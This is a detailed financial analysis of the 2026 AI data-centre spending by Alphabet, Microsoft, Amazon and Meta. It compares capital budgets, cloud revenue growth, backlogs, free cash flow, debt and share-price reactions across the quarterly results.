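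Alphabet's overall operating margin fell from 36.1% in the first quarter to 34%, below analysts' forecasts. Management warned that free cash flow would stay under pressure and that renting outside compute, some of it from SpaceX, would temporarily reduce cloud margins. Pichai defended the rentals, arguing that a few expensive months would let Google keep large customers whose contracts would pay well over several years.

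Analysts' revisions help explain why Alphabet's share price fell despite good sales. According to Kataria, analysts raised their forecasts for 2026 revenue by 2%, or roughly $10 billion, and for capital spending by 7.5%, or about $14 billion. Because Alphabet keeps only part of its revenue as cash, the extra revenue would not cover the extra capital spending. The strong quarter had therefore worsened the near-term outlook for free cash flow.

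### October: Search slows

Third-quarter results followed on October 28. Cloud revenue more than doubled, and free cash flow fell further below zero.

| 2026 results | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (growth in a year) | $109.9 billion (22%) | $119.8 billion (24%) | $127.6 billion (25%) |
| Growth in Search revenue | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Cloud revenue (growth in a year) | $20.0 billion (63%) | $24.8 billion (82%) | $30.7 billion (103%) |
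| Cloud operating margin | 32.9% | 35.6% | 36.2% |
| Backlog | $462 billion | $514 billion | $568 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $45.8 billion | $39.1 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital spending | $35.7 billion | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.1 billion | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |

The first two backlog figures cover only Google Cloud and the third covers the whole company, so the last increase may be slightly overstated.

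On October 29 Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day loss since they began trading in 2004, and the company's market value dropped by about $500 billion. News reports emphasized different causes. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) stressed disappointing earnings and AI spending. *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026) also cited weak advertising. *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (Marketplace, 2026) attributed the fall to poor advertising sales and competition from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

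Search is the more likely trigger for the October fall, because search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Management raised the 2026 budget by $15 billion in July and left it unchanged in October, yet the shares fell much more in October. The news from the cloud business was good. Its margin widened, and Melissa Otto, an S&P Global researcher quoted by Gerut, said investors had feared that it had peaked. A general market worry is an unlikely cause, because four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day.

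Earnings per share also missed expectations, at $2.12 against about $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). A paper loss on investments accounted for 55 cents of the shortfall. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, attributed this loss to the SpaceX stake and called it "accounting noise". That is a fair description of the 55 cents, but the loss doesn't explain the remaining shortfall of about 34 cents.

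Alphabet's cloud operating profit rose by $2.3 billion between the second and third quarters, but the company's total operating profit fell by $0.2 billion. The rest of the company therefore earned about $2.5 billion less, although a $1.0 billion charge for European competition fines may explain part of that. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, concluded that the cloud business had performed well enough and "the problem is everything else".

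Alphabet's quarterly filing contains better evidence on Search. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks on Google's own services grew 8% from a year earlier in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of 2026. The price per click rose 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from the number of clicks. Pichai said the number of search queries grew that quarter at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

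The increase in queries and slower growth in paid clicks are consistent with AI answers satisfying people before they reach an advertisement. Slashdot's *Alphabet Heads For a $500 Billion Drop In Market Value* (2026) reported that searches in AI Mode bring in less revenue than traditional ones.

The slowdown in paid-click growth is evidence against a more comforting interpretation, which is that AI encourages people to ask extra questions that no advertiser would have paid for anyway. An analyst on the April call noted that Google has historically shown ads on only about 20% of queries. Extra questions without ads would lower average revenue per query without costing Google anything, but they would not slow the growth of paid clicks.

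Other factors may have contributed, but analysts knew about them when they forecast 15%, so they do not explain why Google fell short of that forecast. Ashkenazi had warned in July that the third quarter would face a harder comparison because Search had begun to accelerate a year earlier. The football World Cup had lifted advertising in the second quarter, and exchange rates had become slightly unfavorable. Google can still improve how AI Mode makes money. In July it was testing several new kinds of advertisement there, and one quarter is too short to judge them.

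The missing three percentage points amount to about $1.7 billion of revenue in the quarter, which is tiny compared with a $500 billion loss of market value. The reaction makes sense only if investors expected Search to keep slowing. A lasting decline would reduce Alphabet's largest source of profit and force it to raise more outside money for data centers.

### Is the spending earning a return?

Cloud results are the best argument in Alphabet's favor. Dan Ives, who had moved from Wedbush to his own firm, Yorkville Ives, thought they mattered more than the weaker Search figure. A rough test supports that view. Third-quarter cloud revenue was $15.6 billion higher than a year earlier, equivalent to $62 billion a year. Alphabet's capital spending in the twelve months to June was about $132 billion. The earlier illustrative calculation required 31 cents of yearly revenue per dollar spent, so this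 spending would need to bring in about $42 billion a year. Cloud growth alone was about 50% more than that, before counting any benefit to Search or YouTube.

The result is similar for profit. Google Cloud's operating income was $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier, or $30 billion at a yearly rate, which is about 23% of the $132 billion. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the return on the investment, because older data centers and rented capacity also produced some of the growth, and depreciation on the newest equipment had barely begun. Alphabet also keeps the cost of shared AI research outside the cloud division, in a group of activities that lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter.

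Lango criticized Alphabet for now paying for its data centers "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". This is an exaggeration for 2026 so far, because operating cash flow covered 96% of capital spending in the first nine months.

It may describe 2027 better. Management has said only that spending will rise significantly that year and that it will give more details in the fourth quarter. Gerut mentioned $300 billion without giving a source, so that figure is an outside expectation, not company guidance. Under the same 31-cent assumption, the roughly $200 billion planned for 2026 requires about $63 billion in additional yearly revenue, and $300 billion would require about $94 billion. Google Cloud's recent growth would just about cover the $63 billion. To reach $94 billion, Alphabet would have to add revenue 1.5 times as fast as its cloud business did in the past year, or earn the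 difference from its other products.

The backlog gives only partial assurance of growth. Management expected half of earlier backlog totals to become revenue over two years. If the same is true of the $568 billion, it will supply about $35 billion a quarter, compared with cloud revenue of $30.7 billion now. Signed contracts would support current revenue and a little growth, provided that customers, including AI labs, can pay. Further growth has to come from new contracts or from customers using more than they committed to. In July, Pichai said existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%.

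Alphabet's obligations are larger than its backlog. Rijo counted $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that had not yet started. Some of the purchases, including video rights, are unrelated to cloud customers, so the backlog need not cover the whole amount. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and would have to pay only if those companies or their tenants failed to.

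A larger cash deficit is likely before the end of the year. Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so reaching its range of $195 billion to $205 billion requires another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level, free cash flow would be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion. Holiday advertising normally raises fourth-quarter income, which should narrow the gap. Alphabet's cash reserves could cover several such quarters, but a larger deficit may still displease investors, some of whom sold shares over a deficit of $9 billion.

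## Microsoft: the steepest June fall among the big spenders

Microsoft's shares fell about 17% in June, three times as much as Alphabet's and more than any other hyperscaler's except Oracle's. Cingari called it the company's worst month since December 2000. Yet Microsoft published no results in June. Investors had known since April 29 that its cloud business, Azure, was growing 40% a year and that the company planned to spend about $190 billion, and the shares had barely moved that evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

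Microsoft may have fallen so much further than Alphabet because Google Cloud was growing 63% and Microsoft also had an older software business that AI might damage. The size of the budget doesn't explain the difference, since Alphabet planned to spend up to $190 billion itself. Cash doesn't either, since Microsoft had more left after its investments in the first quarter. By late July, Microsoft's shares were down 21% for the year on concerns that it was falling behind, Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported.

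### The $190 billion budget

The $190 billion was Microsoft's own guidance for calendar year 2026, which finance chief Amy Hood gave on the April 29 earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). Cingari credited the figure to Bank of America, and Wittenstein and Vlastelica cited analysts' estimates of slightly more than $190 billion for the same year.

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so the budget covers the second half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027. Most of the money is for the later half. UBS analyst Karl Keirstead estimated on the call that Microsoft would have to spend about $120 billion between July and December.

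Hood attributed roughly $25 billion of the total to higher component prices. The same equipment would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so Microsoft was paying about 15% more for it. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions for six-year servers, Microsoft would need about $9.5 billion of additional revenue a year to justify the $25 billion. Because the extra spending adds no computing capacity, Microsoft can earn that revenue only by charging more or by getting more work out of each machine.

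Hood argued in July that Microsoft's newer contracts reflected the higher costs, and that customers who bought their own servers would suffer more from them. That argument is reasonable while compute is scarce, but it may not apply to contracts signed at older prices. Higher memory prices have also made personal computers more expensive, which contributed to a 22% fall in Microsoft's revenue from Windows licenses and devices in the third quarter.

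The budget has since fallen twice without any real cut in Microsoft's plans. In July Hood restated it as about $175 billion because Microsoft had begun to assume that its buildings last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's assumed life, so accountants are more likely to treat it as an operating lease (an ordinary rental) than as a finance lease (which resembles a purchase). Microsoft counts finance leases as capital spending but leaves out operating leases, although it still has to pay rent on them.

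In October the forecast slipped to about $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered late, as 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉*. Microsoft had spent $118 billion by the end of September, which leaves about $52 billion for the last quarter.

### What the spending was bringing in

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, Azure's growth sped up and Microsoft's operating cash flow rose. But in the third quarter, the backlog stopped growing and free cash flow fell slightly.

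| Calendar quarter of 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure revenue growth in a year | 40% | 43% | 48% |
| Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | over 20 million | over 30 million | not disclosed |
| Commercial backlog (growth in a year) | $627 billion (99%) | $678 billion (84%) | $677 billion (73%) |
| Operating cash flow | $46.7 billion | $55.4 billion | $58 billion |
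| Capital spending, including finance leases | $31.9 billion | $41.0 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Free cash flow | $15.8 billion | $19.6 billion | $18.6 billion |

Microsoft calculates free cash flow by subtracting only the cash it pays for property and equipment. If finance leases and purchases not yet paid for are also subtracted, the surplus falls from $14.8 billion in the first quarter to $12.8 billion in the third.

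In April Microsoft also said its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year, up 123%, or about $20 billion, from a year earlier. At the earlier illustration's 31 cents of yearly revenue per dollar spent, a $190 billion budget would need to bring in about $59 billion a year. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since part of the budget serves ordinary cloud customers and new data centers take time to fill, but it helps explain why such fast growth didn't reassure everyone.

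Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, told Hood in April that investors were nervous because capital spending was growing so much faster than revenue. She replied that about a third of the money went into buildings and other assets meant to earn income over 15 years or more. She said revenue should be compared with spending on chips and servers, which also needed time before they could serve customers.

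In October, Microsoft gave Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, which allowed a better test. Revenue was $33.17 billion, against analysts' forecasts of $32.32 billion, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Growth of 48% means Azure added about $10.8 billion to quarterly revenue in a year, or $43 billion at a yearly rate. Microsoft's capital spending in the first half of 2026 ran at about $146 billion a year, which would require $45 billion under the 31-cent assumption. Azure's growth nearly covered that, before counting any income from Copilot. Google Cloud did better on a similar test, with growth about 50% above the requirement.

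### A backlog figure that was two quarters old

Backlog figures for Microsoft need a date. A newsletter on the April results, *Same Capex, Different Denominators* (2026), put "Microsoft's Azure backlog" at $392 billion. The table in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* gives that amount for the end of September 2025. The newsletter's growth rate of 51% also belongs to that quarter, since the backlog had been $259 billion a year earlier. The correct figure in April was $627 billion. It covers all of Microsoft's commercial contracts, including those for office software and LinkedIn, so it isn't an Azure figure either. (The newsletter also assigned the $190 billion budget to fiscal 2026.)

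Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release gives the latest total as $677 billion. Microsoft expects about 30% of it to become revenue within twelve months, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. That is about $203 billion, or roughly four-fifths of the current annual revenue from Microsoft's cloud products. New bookings in the third quarter were 12% lower than a year earlier, when Microsoft signed unusually large Azure contracts.

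### Reliance on OpenAI

OpenAI accounted for much of the backlog's growth. In the results Microsoft reported in April, the backlog had grown 99%, or 26% excluding OpenAI. Two days before those results, the exclusivity terms between the two companies changed, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Investors therefore had to ask both whether OpenAI could pay for what it had ordered and how much of its later business would go elsewhere.

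Hood replied in July that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue had come from customers other than the developers of leading AI models (Microsoft, 2026, call transcript). Those customers also accounted for all of the backlog's growth between March and June. This is good evidence that Microsoft's current income doesn't depend on OpenAI. It is less reassuring about future income, because OpenAI makes up a larger share of the backlog than of current revenue.

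Microsoft has since gained another large AI customer. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033. That averages nearly $7 billion a year and makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but not on AI labs as a group. Chief executive Satya Nadella told analysts in October that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" was "not a business". He said Microsoft would take big orders at the right price but wanted a broad base of companies (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026).

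### Copilot and the older software business

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, is Microsoft's main attempt to sell AI directly to those companies. Its list price is $30 per user per month, and its slow start worried investors. Paid seats rose from 15 million to 20 million in the first quarter and to 30 million in the second. Uptake was therefore improving quickly by the time of the sell-off, but shareholders didn't learn of the second increase until late July.

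The income is still small compared with the budget. At list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Directions on Microsoft found that many customers were paying 20% to 40% less. If every customer did, the seats would bring in $6.5 billion to $8.6 billion a year, which would justify at most $28 billion of capital spending under the same 31-cent assumption.

In October Nadella declined to update the number of paid seats. Microsoft instead reported that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter. More frequent use is encouraging because customers who use Copilot are more likely to renew, but it also requires more compute. The company is adding usage-based charges to its subscriptions to earn more from heavy users. Hood expects office customers to accept these charges more slowly than programmers have.

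Usage charges are also Microsoft's answer to the fear that AI will undermine its older software business. Companies pay per user for Microsoft 365, its package of office programs. Microsoft could have fewer users to charge for if AI agents let companies employ fewer people, or if the agents do the work in another company's program. Brad Warden, a portfolio manager at Nomura Asset Management, said the big AI spenders "are guilty until proven innocent" on potential disruption.

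Microsoft 365 has shown little sign of such damage so far. Paid commercial seats grew 6% in the second quarter and 5% in the third, while revenue growth for the business cloud version rose from 14% to 17%. Customers were paying more per seat. Part of the improvement came from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose sales Microsoft had counted with Azure in July, so the revenue growth rates may not be strictly comparable.

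Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for managing sales, finance and customer service, gave more reason for concern. Its revenue growth fell from 22% in the first quarter to 13% in the second, partly because the earlier year had been strong. In April, Hood had already reported weaker renewals as customers weighed buying ordinary seats against paying for usage. Customer service is one of the first kinds of office work that companies have handed to AI agents, so Dynamics may be an early sign of what could happen to Microsoft's larger products.

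### Scarce compute and cheap shares

Microsoft's strongest defense in June was that it could not meet the demand it already had. Hood expected the compute shortage to last at least through 2026. Microsoft split new machines between Azure, Copilot, its own research and the replacement of old servers, so Azure's 40% growth partly reflected how much compute Microsoft chose to give it. When engineers freed up extra capacity in the second quarter, customers bought it before the quarter ended. This supports the claim that more data centers would have meant more revenue at the time, but it doesn't show what customers will pay once compute is plentiful.

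Moerdler asked in July what Microsoft would do if the industry had built too much. Hood said it could slow its purchases of chips, the largest part of the cost, because they arrive relatively soon after Microsoft orders them. Short-lived equipment such as chips made up about 75% of capital spending by the third quarter, up from half the year before, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

Microsoft can stop buying more easily than before, but it has less time to earn back what it has already spent, because short-lived equipment depreciates faster than buildings. If the equipment lasts six years and buildings last 25, a quarter's spending of $45.2 billion adds about $4.7 billion of yearly depreciation when it is split evenly between them, and $6.1 billion when three-quarters goes to equipment.

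Investors could also argue that the share price already reflected most of this. In late July Microsoft traded at 19 times expected profit, below its ten-year average of 27. At that average, the shares would have been about 42% higher on the same expected profit. But they were cheap only if Microsoft earned that profit, and rising depreciation and the threat to its software gave investors reason to doubt the forecasts.

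### From July to the present

Microsoft's shares rose about 9% to $426.03 in after-hours trading on July 29, according to *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (Huamani, 2026). Azure and Copilot had both grown faster, and Hood expected free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. Earnings of $4.74 a share, adjusted for the OpenAI stake, included 27 cents from one-off items, mainly a gain on Microsoft's investment in Anthropic. Without those items, earnings would still have beaten the $4.24 analysts expected.

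Alphabet had reported much faster cloud growth a week earlier, and its shares had fallen about 7%. The main difference was that Alphabet, unlike Microsoft, had raised its budget and run a cash deficit. Just before Microsoft reported, Jason Lemire, chief investment officer at Bold Wealth Partners, had said of attitudes to capital spending that "now it is the less the better". Microsoft's shares also started from a lower point because they had already fallen so far.

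Microsoft's October report was also good. Azure beat forecasts, operating income grew 21%, and the shares rose between 2% and 4% after hours. Microsoft forecasts Azure growth of 49% to 50% for the current quarter. Capital spending was $45.2 billion, below the company's own forecast of more than $50 billion, as Bishop noted in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). Investors who welcomed the lower figure may see the rest of the spending within a few months, because much of the delayed capacity is due in the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate.

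The latest available price, published beside the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), is $523.88, which values Microsoft at $3.81 trillion. The price is about 34% higher than it was just before the July results. Reversing a 17% loss takes a gain of about 21%, so shareholders who held on through June have probably recovered that month's losses. A Yicai headline had already put the company's value back at $4 trillion on October 13, so most of the recovery came before the October report.

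## Amazon: a $200 billion plan that used up its free cash flow

Amazon planned to spend more in 2026 than any other hyperscaler, and investors objected immediately. On February 5, Amazon (2026) forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, roughly 50% more than the $131.8 billion it spent in 2025. Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures* reported that the forecast was well above analysts' expectations. FreightWaves' *Amazon posts Q4 gains from fulfillment orders and faster last-mile delivery* reported that the shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading, while Shelf Awareness' *Amazon's Fourth Quarter* (2026) put the drop at 10%. Earnings had also missed forecasts slightly, but AWS had just had its fastest growth in more than three years, so the spending plan was the more likely cause of the drop.

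### What the money buys

Chief executive Andy Jassy said the $200 billion was for existing businesses and for AI, chips, robotics and satellites, but Amazon hasn't published a breakdown. The robots move goods in its warehouses, and the satellites are for Amazon Leo, an internet service that had nearly 400 in orbit by July, enough to begin offering connections this year.

Treating the whole budget as AI spending therefore overstates Amazon's bet, though probably not by much. Amazon attributes the increase in its spending mainly to AI, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported in October that most of the year's spending was going to AWS. Jassy had already raised the budget to about $220 billion in July, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

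### Where the cash went

Amazon's free cash flow fell 95% to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March, from $25.9 billion a year earlier, according to its April release. Operating cash flow rose by $34.6 billion, but capital spending rose by $59.3 billion. Amazon reports free cash flow over twelve months because paying many suppliers early in the year for goods it sold over the holidays always makes its first quarter look poor.

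The deficit has since grown. The third-quarter cash figures below come from subtracting earlier quarters from Amazon's twelve-month totals.

| 2026 results | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue (growth in a year) | $37.6 billion (28%) | $42.2 billion (37%) | $46.0 billion (39%) |
| AWS operating income | $14.2 billion | $16.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $26.0 billion | $45.4 billion | $42.4 billion |
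| Capital spending | $43.2 billion | $53.1 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | −$17.2 billion | −$7.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Free cash flow over twelve months | $1.2 billion | −$7.6 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Some reports put first-quarter capital spending at $44.2 billion instead of $43.2 billion. The higher figure is what Amazon paid for property and equipment, and the lower one subtracts about $1 billion it received from equipment sales and incentives. The $220 billion budget appears to be based on the lower measure.

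On that measure Amazon had spent $172 billion by the end of September, leaving about $48 billion in its budget for the fourth quarter. If it kept to that and operating cash flow matched the $54.5 billion of the last holiday quarter, it would have a surplus of about $7 billion. But Amazon may well exceed its budget, because keeping to it would mean cutting spending by more than a third in three months, and the company expects to spend "meaningfully more" next year.

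### What the bonds commit Amazon to

In March Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in the United States and Europe, according to the Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). Amazon's accounts show $53.4 billion of proceeds from long-term debt for the whole first quarter, a difference that fees and rounding could explain. Amazon raised another $13.6 billion in the second quarter, bringing the six-month total to $67.0 billion, compared with $15.7 billion in all of 2025.

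Amazon must pay interest on these bonds and return the full sum when they mature, whether or not the data centers earn enough. But unlike Alphabet's share sale, the bonds leave all later growth to existing shareholders. The interest is easy to afford. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, $54 billion of bonds would cost $2.7 billion a year, less than 3% of the $104.5 billion in operating income Amazon earned in the twelve months to September. Repaying the principal is the larger obligation. If Amazon still has a cash deficit when the bonds mature, it will have to borrow again at whatever rate lenders then demand.

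Little of this cost has appeared in the accounts so far. Amazon paid $736 million of interest on its debt in the second quarter, up from $523 million a year earlier, according to its July release. The figure excludes interest on projects under construction. Accountants add that interest to the cost of the building or equipment, so it reduces profit only later, through depreciation.

The bonds paid for more than data centers. Amazon's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was −$24.9 billion, which excludes a further $39.8 billion it spent, mainly on acquisitions and stakes in private companies. The shortfall and this extra spending total $64.7 billion, almost exactly what Amazon raised in long-term debt after repayments. Free cash flow alone therefore understates Amazon's need for outside money.

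### How fast AWS is turning capacity into income

AWS grew 28% in the first quarter, its fastest growth in 15 quarters, and its growth has sped up twice since. AWS is larger than Azure and Google Cloud but still grows more slowly than either in percentage terms. In the year to the third quarter, its quarterly revenue rose by about $13.0 billion, compared with $10.8 billion for Azure and $15.6 billion for Google Cloud.

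AWS's revenue grew by $52 billion at a yearly rate. Amazon's capital spending in the twelve months to June was $169 billion. If each dollar must bring in 31 cents of yearly revenue, as assumed for the other companies, Amazon would need about $52 billion, which AWS alone just provides. If a fifth of the money went to warehouses, satellites and other businesses, AWS would need only $42 billion. Amazon does slightly better than Microsoft on this test and clearly worse than Alphabet. Amazon also trails Alphabet on profit. AWS's operating income grew by $25 billion at a yearly rate, or 15% of the capital spending, compared with about 23% at Google Cloud.

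The timing of the spending makes this test somewhat harsh. Jassy told analysts in April that Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and hardware 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, according to *Same Capex, Different Denominators*. Much of the $169 billion was therefore not yet earning anything in the third quarter.

Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were renting the capacity almost as quickly. That is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how long the equipment takes to earn back its price. Jassy gave no figures for that. He said only that AI margins were "rapidly improving" and ahead of where the ordinary cloud business had been at a similar age (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

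AWS's overall margin lends this some support. Operating income was 38.6% of revenue in the third quarter, up from about 35% a year earlier, despite higher depreciation and memory prices. Jassy attributed part of AWS's margin advantage to owning data centers or leasing them for long periods. He said that renting instead from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in AI compute, lowers a cloud provider's operating margin by about 35 percentage points. That would eliminate nearly all of AWS's margin on business served with rented capacity. Jassy was criticizing competitors, but Alphabet has also warned that rented capacity will reduce its cloud margins.

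In July, AWS's AI business passed an annual rate of $25 billion, still only about 15% of AWS's total. AWS's overall annual rate had risen by $45 billion in twelve months. Even if all the AI revenue was new, about $20 billion of that increase came from ordinary computing, storage and other services. Jassy argues that AI brings in much of this business too, because customers keep their data and applications close to the models that use them. If so, the AI figure understates what the new data centers earn. But companies also had other reasons to move work to the cloud, and Amazon doesn't publish figures that separate the business AI brought in from the rest.

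#### Chips and backlog

Amazon designs some of its own chips, including Trainium for AI and Graviton for general computing. The chip business passed an annual revenue rate of $20 billion in April and $25 billion in July. AWS's revenue already includes this money, because AWS customers pay for the chips by renting machines that contain them. The $25 billion for chips also overlaps with the $25 billion for AI, since Trainium presumably counts toward both.

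The main benefit of the chips is lower cost, because Amazon doesn't have to pay another chip designer's profit margin. More than half of the 2.1 million AI chips it received in the year to April were Trainium. By then, customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, according to Parameter. Amazon intends to offer the chips outside AWS from late 2027, as Google already does with its TPUs. Those sales would bring in new revenue without requiring Amazon to build the data centers.

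AWS's backlog was $578 billion at the end of September, nearly three times the $200 billion management reported a year earlier in AllMind's *Q3 2025 Amazon.com Inc Earnings Call* (2025). At the current rate, it equals about three years of AWS revenue, while Alphabet's backlog equals more than four and a half years of Google Cloud revenue. A few customers account for much of AWS's backlog. OpenAI has promised AWS $138 billion in two agreements, equivalent to almost a quarter of the backlog, and Anthropic is another very large customer.

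### Why well-known fund managers bought the shares

On June 25, during the second wave of selling, *Bill Ackman, David Tepper, and other billionaire fund managers* (Gerut, 2026) reported that several prominent investors were "quietly piling into Amazon". Most of the purchases predated that selling. Large American fund managers disclose their holdings once a quarter, several weeks after the quarter ends. Tepper's fund, Appaloosa Management, nearly doubled its stake between January and March and reported this on May 15, according to *David Tepper Trimmed Nvidia and AMD, but Doubled Down* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Sanders Capital doubled its stake in the same quarter, and Ackman's Pershing Square had begun buying about a year earlier.

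Sanders' 29.8 million shares were worth about $6.2 billion, or $208 each, when the quarter ended. *Alphabet Sinks 6%, Amazon Slides 4% Amid AI Capex Anxiety* (Moadel, 2026) reported a midday price of around $234 on June 22, which was about 12% higher even though Amazon fell about 5% that day. Tepper bought more shares between April and June, according to Webull, but the quarterly total doesn't show whether he bought them before or after the fall.

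The managers thought Amazon was cheap. *Micron drives global tech stock rally as traders abandon their fear* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Amazon's shares had risen 10.1% in twelve months, while Nvidia's had gained 35% and Micron's 719%. The comparison with Micron is weak evidence, since Micron's profits had also multiplied. Amazon's operating income is better evidence, because it had grown 30% in the year to the first quarter, three times as fast as the share price. Net income had grown faster, but it included a $16.8 billion gain on Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Morningstar's *Amazon Earnings* had also called the shares "moderately undervalued" after the February results.

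The weakness in this reasoning is that depreciation has not caught up with the spending yet. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose 68% from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, but depreciation and similar charges only 31%.

### The July and October results

Amazon's July results supported the buyers. AWS grew 37%, easily beating forecasts, and the shares rose even though Jassy added $20 billion to the budget. A smaller increase had sent Alphabet's shares down the week before. One difference was that Amazon's operating income of $27.5 billion was well above its forecast of $20 billion to $24 billion, while Alphabet's margin had disappointed investors.

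The October results were mixed. AWS grew faster again, and Amazon's October release reports the highest operating margin in the company's history. But Bishop (2026) reported in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* that earnings of $1.89 a share missed analysts' estimates and that the shares fell more than 7% after hours. D'Innocenzio also cited the cash deficit and a cautious holiday sales forecast. Amazon expects fourth-quarter sales to grow 12% to 16% and operating income to be between $28.5 billion and $33.5 billion, up from $25.0 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

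Retail sales looked weaker than they were because Amazon had moved Prime Day, its annual sale, into the second quarter in most large countries. Without the move, total sales would have grown about 16% instead of 12%. But Amazon had warned of this in July, so analysts had time to allow for it.

The fund managers were right about AWS, whose growth rose from 28% to 39% in two quarters. But Amazon's cash position became far worse than the March figures had suggested, and investors were less tolerant of it in October than in July. *Billionaire Seth Klarman Has 18% of His $5 Billion Stock Portfolio* (Beren, 2026) reported in November that Klarman's Baupost Group, one of the earlier buyers, had bought no more shares, though Amazon remained its largest holding. Other managers have bought in, and Hedgeweek's *Amazon tops hedge fund holdings as Lone Pine builds $1.4bn stake* counted 366 with positions,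 more than for any other stock among major hedge funds. With so many holders, a future fall could be steeper if they all sold at once, as happened with chip shares in June.

Jassy now expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of about 40% a year for five years, or 18% a year for ten. If AWS ends 2026 with about $176 billion of revenue, two years of 40% growth would add $168 billion. At 31 cents of added revenue per dollar of capital spending, that would justify spending about $270 billion a year, which leaves room for a larger budget in 2027. Growth of 30% would justify only $195 billion a year, less than Amazon is already spending.

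Amazon has planned its capital spending eight to ten quarters ahead. It will have paid for much of the new capacity before it knows which of those growth rates it will get.

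## Meta: AI spending without a cloud business to rent it out

Meta has the smallest 2026 budget of the four hyperscalers, but outsiders find it the hardest to judge. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon report cloud revenue that rises as new capacity opens. Meta had no large cloud business in June, and advertising brought in about 98% of its revenue. It therefore had to recover the cost of its data centers through better advertising and new products.

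### The April budget

On April 29 Meta (2026) raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, though some reports in June still gave the older range. The company attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices, so much of the extra money would not buy more compute. To a lesser extent, it also cited data center costs for capacity in later years.

Finance chief Susan Li gave analysts another reason: "We have continued to underestimate our compute needs" (Fortune, 2026). This explanation was more worrying for investors, because a company that keeps underestimating its needs may well raise its budget again.

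Meta's shares fell more than 6% after hours, WTOP (2026) reported, although revenue had grown 33% and the company still had $12.4 billion of free cash flow in the quarter. Microsoft announced a much larger budget the same evening, and its shares barely moved. Meta's budget may not explain all of the fall in its shares, because the company also reported a slight quarterly drop in daily users and warned of possible losses in court.

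### What advertising shows

Meta can show more ads if AI keeps people on Facebook and Instagram longer, and advertisers will pay more for each ad if AI matches ads to people more closely. Meta publishes both the number of ads and their price.

| 2026 results | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue (growth in a year) | $55.0 billion (33%) | $59.4 billion (27%) | $63.1 billion (26%) |
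| Growth in ads shown | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Growth in average price per ad | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Operating income (change in a year) | $22.9 billion (+30%) | $18.8 billion (−8%) | $13.0 billion (−37%) |
| Legal charges deducted from it | – | $2.4 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating cash flow | $32.2 billion | $31.9 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital spending | $19.8 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
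| Free cash flow | $12.4 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Showing more ads would normally lower their price, so the rise in both means demand for Meta's ads grew. Exchange rates helped in the first quarter. Without them, advertising revenue would have grown 29%, which implies that prices rose only about 8%. The same calculation for the second quarter gives 10% to 11%, so underlying price growth sped up.

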